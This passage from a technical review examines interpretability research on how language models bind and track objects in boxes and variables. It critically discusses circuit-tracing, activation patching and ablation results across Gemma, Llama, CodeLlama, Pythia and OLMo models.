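The closest attempt at replication is the 2026 rebinding study, discussed earlier for its random circuits in Llama-3B. Its prompts list the contents of three boxes, such as "Box R contains the rabbit", with the sock in Box S and the toy in Box T. An instruction then swaps the contents of Boxes R and S. The prompt asks what Box R contains and ends with "Answer:", so the correct output is "sock". The researchers traced circuits in two Gemma models from Google and two newer Llama models by path patching and then pruning.

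They found five groups. But they had used the roles from Llama-7B to guide their search, so the resemblance to Llama-7B's groups is not fully independent confirmation.

| | Gemma-9B | Gemma-12B | Llama-3B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, answer retrievers | 11 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| B, dereferencers | 17 | 29 | 20 | 25 |
| C, position updaters | 9 | 18 | 5 | 4 |
| D, swap position transmitters | 1 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
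| E, binding anchors | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit, out of all heads | 38 of 672 | 83 of 768 | 42 of 672 | 40 of 1,024 |
| Accuracy of the full model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy of the circuit | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy of random heads | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The circuits keep most of each model's accuracy with 4–11% of its heads, while random heads do about as well as guessing among three objects. Accuracy doesn't reflect all of the loss, though. The correct object leads the other candidates by an average of 8.87 logits in the full Gemma-9B, but by only 2.76 in its circuit. In Llama-3B, the lead grows from 0.84 in the full model to 2.32 in the circuit, which suggests that some of the omitted heads reduce the correct object's lead, as they may in Llama-7B.

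The binding anchors are the weakest part of the replication. Their group is empty after pruning in Gemma-9B and Llama-3B, and has a single head in Llama-8B. If the residual stream already holds the information, as suggested earlier, then no group of heads in the circuit is responsible for it. The nearest counterpart in Llama-7B is Group D, whose function is also unknown. (The letters match only loosely: Group D in the swap circuits handles the swap.)

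Some heads again belong to more than one group. In Gemma-9B, L21H7 is both an answer retriever and a position updater. Two of Llama-8B's four position updaters, L12H25 and L13H21, are also dereferencers.

### What the pointer and content tests show

To find out what the groups do, the researchers used two kinds of prompt pair and patched only the heads' attention patterns (where they attend), not the information they copy.

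In the pointer test, the alternate prompt lists Box S with the egg first and Box R with the tree second, then swaps their contents, so Box R holds the egg, which was mentioned first. If a group's attention selects the place, giving it the alternate pattern should make it attend to the first place in the original prompt, which holds "rabbit". In the content test, only the objects change and the right place stays the same, so the score of "egg" should not change unless the patch transfers the object.

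Patching Group B in Gemma-9B raised the logit for "rabbit" by 6.79 in the pointer test and the logit for "egg" by 0.26 in the content test. Patching Group A raised the "rabbit" logit by 2.17 and lowered the "egg" logit by 0.29. The researchers conclude that Group B mainly selects an address and does not transfer content.

The first half of that conclusion is sound, since Group B's attention clearly affects which object the model names. The content test adds very little evidence. An attention pattern distributes a head's attention over the words of its prompt, and the original prompt contains no egg, so a head that only copied objects would also pass. It would even pass the pointer test, because attending to "rabbit" would make it copy "rabbit".

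Group B in Gemma-9B may do some copying. In Llama-7B, Group B attends to the letter in the question and Group A attends to the object in the list. In Gemma-9B, the researchers measured how Group B divides its attention among the boxes and objects in the list, which makes it look more like Llama-7B's Group A. The layers also don't fit a simple handover from Group B to Group A. Nine of the 17 Group B heads are in layer 28 or later, while seven of the 11 Group A heads are in layers 21 to 27. Those nine can influence only the other four Group A heads, which are in layers 38 to 40.

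In the other three models, patching Group A reportedly raised the score for "egg" and lowered the score for "rabbit", which the researchers take as a sign that Group A retrieves the object. But patching attention patterns alone can't bring in a word that the prompt lacks. Either the cross-model experiment patched the heads' full outputs, although the text refers back to the attention-pattern method, or the rise in "egg" is a side effect of a broader shift in the scores.

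If the researchers patched outputs, the result is good evidence for an object group in those models, similar to the object test in Llama-7B, but it is not comparable with the Gemma-9B figures, which come from a different intervention. Running both versions in all four models would settle this. Llama-3B is an exception either way, because its Group B did not show the clear pointer effect found in the others.

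### Changing what Group B matches

Group B could find the right place by matching binding IDs in its queries and keys. The researchers averaged Group B's queries and keys over 100 prompts for each binding ID. The difference between two IDs' averages gave a direction for shifting a query or key from one ID to the other.

If the head matches IDs, either shifting the query or exchanging the IDs in the keys should redirect its attention to the other item. Shifting the query and the original item's keys together should leave attention where it was, because the two still match. The first number in each table cell is the change in the log ratio of attention, with positive values favouring the other item. The second is the change, in logits, in the other object's lead over the original answer.

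| Change | Gemma-9B | Gemma-12B | Llama-3B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 / 0.48 | −0.12 / −0.69 | −0.10 / 0.21 | 0.17 / 1.02 |
| Query | 2.66 / 4.25 | 0.26 / 0.41 | −0.46 / 0.15 | 0.18 / 0.83 |
| Keys of boxes and objects | 2.08 / 3.51 | 0.29 / 0.10 | 1.32 / 1.03 | 1.20 / 2.92 |
| Keys of boxes only | 1.92 / 0.04 | −0.33 / −0.05 | 2.23 / 0.06 | 1.59 / −0.02 |
| Keys of objects only | 2.25 / 4.35 | 0.87 / 0.23 | 0.29 / 0.69 | 0.78 / 2.70 |
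| Query and keys | −0.12 / 1.57 | −0.04 / −0.49 | 1.69 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 1.05 |

The results for Gemma-9B fit the prediction well. Shifting the query multiplied the ratio of attention between the two items by about 14 (e^2.66). Shifting the keys as well cancelled the effect on attention, but not all of the effect on the answer.

In the Llama models, shifting the query had no more effect than shifting it in a random direction, while shifting the keys redirected attention. The researchers describe Llama as relying mainly on the keys. But the queries must still identify the target in some way that the averages miss, because otherwise Group B's heads would attend to the same place whichever box the question named. The queries may use a nonlinear code, which the researchers mention as a limitation, or the letter on the box. The averages would miss the letter because random letters average out over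 100 prompts, and a direct match by letter is possible because these prompts name the box before its object.

The contrast between the two families also depends heavily on Gemma-9B, since Gemma-12B shows at most weak evidence of the same pattern. In Gemma-12B, shifting the query changed the attention ratio by a factor of only 1.3, and the item receiving the most attention switched in 4% of cases, compared with 8% for a random direction. The objects' keys had the largest effect on attention.

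In all four models, shifting only the boxes' keys left the answer almost unchanged, even in the three where it moved a good deal of attention. Group B therefore seems to affect the answer through its attention to the objects, which is another reason to suspect that it does part of the fetching.

### When the model works out the new state

In the swap study, the model resolves most of the swap at the end of the prompt rather than updating a record of every box as it reads. Patching the full stop after the swap instruction mainly affected the box mentioned there, so some information about the swap is available before the question. Patching the final colon had a stronger effect, which was consistent whichever box the question named. The researchers found the same with five boxes and an additional, irrelevant swap.

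*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reaches a similar conclusion for the put, remove and move operations of the original box task. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the final token's vector in CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained on program code. Classifiers that predicted which box each object was in had an accuracy below 30% on objects mentioned in the prompt, where chance was about 12%. Others predicted only whether an object was in the queried box, and their accuracy reached nearly 90%, where chance was 50%.

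The second figure overstates how well these classifiers work, because most of the objects in a prompt are not in the queried box, so "no" is usually right. When the classifiers did place an object in the queried box, they were right 57% of the time, and they found 63% of the objects that were there. Still, the final token evidently holds more information about the queried box than about the rest of the list.

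The model doesn't seem to work through the operations one by one in successive layers either. If it did, classifiers for earlier states of the box should have peaked in earlier layers than classifiers for its final state, but they did not. The results were similar in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

Both studies thus support the same general claim, that models gather the relevant information once the question is given. Prakash and colleagues had described something similar for boxes whose contents never change. Of the three claims, this one has the broadest support.

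### Putting an object into a box

Heads can also be compared within one model, because CodeLlama-13B has two circuits, one for objects in the initial list and one for objects added later. Both searches used the same four stages as the Llama-7B search, so both were bound to produce Groups A, B, C and D.

| Group | Heads in the circuit for the initial list | Heads in the circuit for added objects | Overlap |
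|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 37 | The largest |
| B | 26 | 20 | Substantial |
| C | 25 | 40 | Small |
| D | 10 | 21 | Small |

The two circuits share some of the heads that work at the end of the prompt but few of those that work at the box labels. Gemma-2-2B showed the same pattern. Its group sizes again depended on a cut-off. The first search put only two heads in Group B for added objects, and this rose to four when the researchers enlarged the circuit until it recovered 90% of the model's performance.

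The position signal is more stable than the groups of heads that produce it. When the researchers replaced the final token's vector in the middle layers with one from a prompt that had different objects in a different order, the model named the objects at the corresponding places in the original prompt. They then used DCM to find the directions that carry this signal, once for objects in the initial list and once for added objects. Either set of directions worked about equally well for both kinds of object.

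Different heads in Groups C and D can therefore feed a position signal that later heads read in one common form. This supports the modular account of how the parts connect, because one could describe what arrives at the end of the prompt without knowing which heads sent it, much as Simon's idea of the aggregate requires. There is less support for the account of the parts themselves, because a list of Group C heads for one kind of sentence would be nearly useless for the other. The patch also replaced the whole vector at the final token, so it does not show that Group B wrote the signal.

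These circuits explain less of the behaviour than their accuracies suggest, because they cover only how a model retrieves one object, which is just part of tracking what a box contains. CodeLlama-13B's first word was a correct object in 91% of the prompts, and the circuit analysis used only such cases. The model gave the complete contents of the box in just 19%. Usually it named only the original objects or only the added ones. Gemma-2-2B gave the complete answer in 1% of cases.

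Prakash and colleagues ran separate object, label and position tests on every group of heads, but the swap study and the CodeLlama work did not run them on every group. The claim that the same groups exist in other model families so far still depends mainly on where the heads work and what they attend to.

### Removing an object

Removal is the clearest example of an operation that object, label and position functions don't cover. If the clock and the jar are in Box 2 and the prompt includes "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model has to avoid naming the jar, which it would otherwise retrieve correctly.

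*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* finds that the model marks the removed object with a tag. Classifiers could read from the vectors at both "jar" and "2" whether the jar had been removed from box 2. When the researchers erased this information at the "jar" token in an early layer, the model named the jar again. Erasing it at "2" had no such effect, so the information there apparently plays no part in the removal.

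A tag on "jar" alone doesn't record which box the jar came from. A removed object fell in the ranking relative to other objects even when the question was about a different box. This shortcut is harmless in the original dataset because each kind of object appears only once, so removing it from everywhere gives the right answer. The researchers predicted that the shortcut would fail in three new situations and tested each with 300 prompts. The table shows how often the model wrongly treated the object as gone.

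| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the prompt removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
| The prompt removes a peach and then puts it into another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag corrected 59–74% of the errors in the first two situations, which is strong evidence that the tag causes them. In the third situation, it corrected only 24% of CodeLlama-13B's errors. There the model also has to account for the order of the two operations, and erasing the tag can't make it do that. Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever made the error in the third situation, so it must have some way to override the tag or account for the order.

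Whether object, label and position are enough depends on the operation. They may be enough for a swap, where the researchers propose that the model leaves the objects where the prompt first mentioned them and changes which position it reads from. Adding an object requires the model to return more than one answer. When the researchers disrupted the tag that marks an added object as present, CodeLlama-13B usually still named the same number of objects, and about 80% of its errors were objects next to the right one. The researchers suggest that a separate mechanism tracks the number of objects.

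Removal requires information about whether an object still exists, which none of the three functions supplies. The researchers tested whether later components use the tag as a position. Patching the whole removal phrase gave the predicted answer in at most about 15% of cases, so position is probably not the main signal. They found no circuit of heads for removal.

There may be no fourth group. If the removal tag is part of the vector at the object's name, the value fetchers (Group A) could read it there and give the object less weight. Removal would then change the input to these heads without adding a group. One could test this by erasing the tag only from Group A's input and checking whether the jar reappears in the model's answer. According to the classifiers and erasure experiments, the model handles a move by combining both operations, tagging the object as removed and marking it as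 present in the new box.

### Binding names to cities

The box studies identified their groups by searching for heads that affect the answer. Picking heads by what they attend to is quicker, but *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) shows that this method can fail badly. Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each have about a billion active parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token.

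One of four tasks was to complete prompts such as "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". Xu chose the five heads in each model that attended most selectively from the end of the prompt to the correct city, then mean-ablated them. Xu also ablated previous-token heads, which attend to the word just before, and induction heads, which attend to what followed an earlier copy of the current text. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

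| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 49.0% | 79.0% | 91.0% |
| Five chosen for attending to the correct city | +37.4 | −26.6 | −9.2 |
| Previous-token heads | −5.8 | −32.0 | −37.6 |
| Induction heads | −13.8 | −17.6 | about −6 |
| Five random heads in the same layers | −7.6 | +6.0 | about −6 |

In Pythia, removing the five heads that seemed to find the answer raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and removing any one of them raised it by 13 to 23 points. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of any text. The five had attended to the correct city only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as to the wrong one, so the selection was weak. When Xu excluded heads that attend mainly to the first token, the next five did support the task, and removing them lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. Three of those were induction heads.

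The same correction failed in OLMo. The five selected heads also attend mainly to the first token, but three help with the task, one hurts performance and one has no effect. With these five excluded, ablating the remaining set changed accuracy by only 0.8 points. Xu recommends ablating the heads one at a time, the same kind of check that revealed the differences within Group A.

On the binding task, previous-token heads had the largest effect in both OLMo (−32.0) and OLMoE (−37.6). Xu therefore overstates the differences on this task by concluding that no two combinations of task and model had the same main type of head with an effect of similar size. Pythia differed from the other two, but at 49% it could hardly do the task. The models differed more clearly on the missing-name task, although all three preferred the right name in more than 99% of prompts. Previous-token heads mattered most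 in Pythia, heads attending to the repeated name in OLMo, and heads attending to the missing name in OLMoE.

For the box circuits, the warning applies most directly to labels based on attention patterns, such as "structure readers". It applies less to membership in Groups A to C, because path patching selected those heads for their effect. Xu's prompts also repeat the list's wording in the question, which allows some of the copying that Prakash and colleagues reordered their prompts to prevent. That repetition may partly explain the importance of previous-token and induction heads, the usual parts of a copying mechanism.

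### A small model trained only to follow variables

Pretrained models learn binding along with everything else, which could explain why their heads have mixed jobs. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) removed that complication in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* by training a 37.8-million-parameter transformer only on short programs. Each program had 16 assignments, such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", followed by a question about one variable. To answer a question about z, the model had to follow the chain back to 8. Chains had up to four steps, and the trained model was right more than 99.9% of the time.

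To trace the number through the model, Wu and colleagues changed it at the start of the chain and patched one head at a time. A few heads stood out:

- L6H5, and to a lesser extent L7H7, handled the first step of the chain.
- L7H2, L8H3 and L9H4 handled most of the second and third steps.
- L11H2, L11H3 and L11H7 brought the number to the end of the program.

These heads specialise by stage rather than by kind of information. All of them move the number, but the experiment could not have detected a head that only compares variable names, because the names were the same in both runs. The model reuses heads even though it has a single task. L8H3 takes part in two successive steps, much as L11H23 in Llama-7B belongs to three groups at different tokens.

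The division was again cleaner inside the residual stream. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that carried the number and 26 that carried the variable's name. Swapping only the number directions between two programs had the intended effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%. This resembles a separation between object and label, in a task where the name always comes before its value.

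The model also has a second way to reach the answer. Early in training it learned to guess the number on the first line, which is often correct, and it kept this heuristic after learning to follow chains. When the answer is on the first line of a program with a longer chain, the number goes almost directly to the end, bypassing the intermediate steps. A circuit traced on such programs would therefore differ from one traced on the others, even though the model, the task and the accuracy are the same. Wu and colleagues trained the model from six random starting points and saw the same phases of learning each time, but they traced the heads in only one run, so it is unknown whether the same division of labour would develop in the other five.
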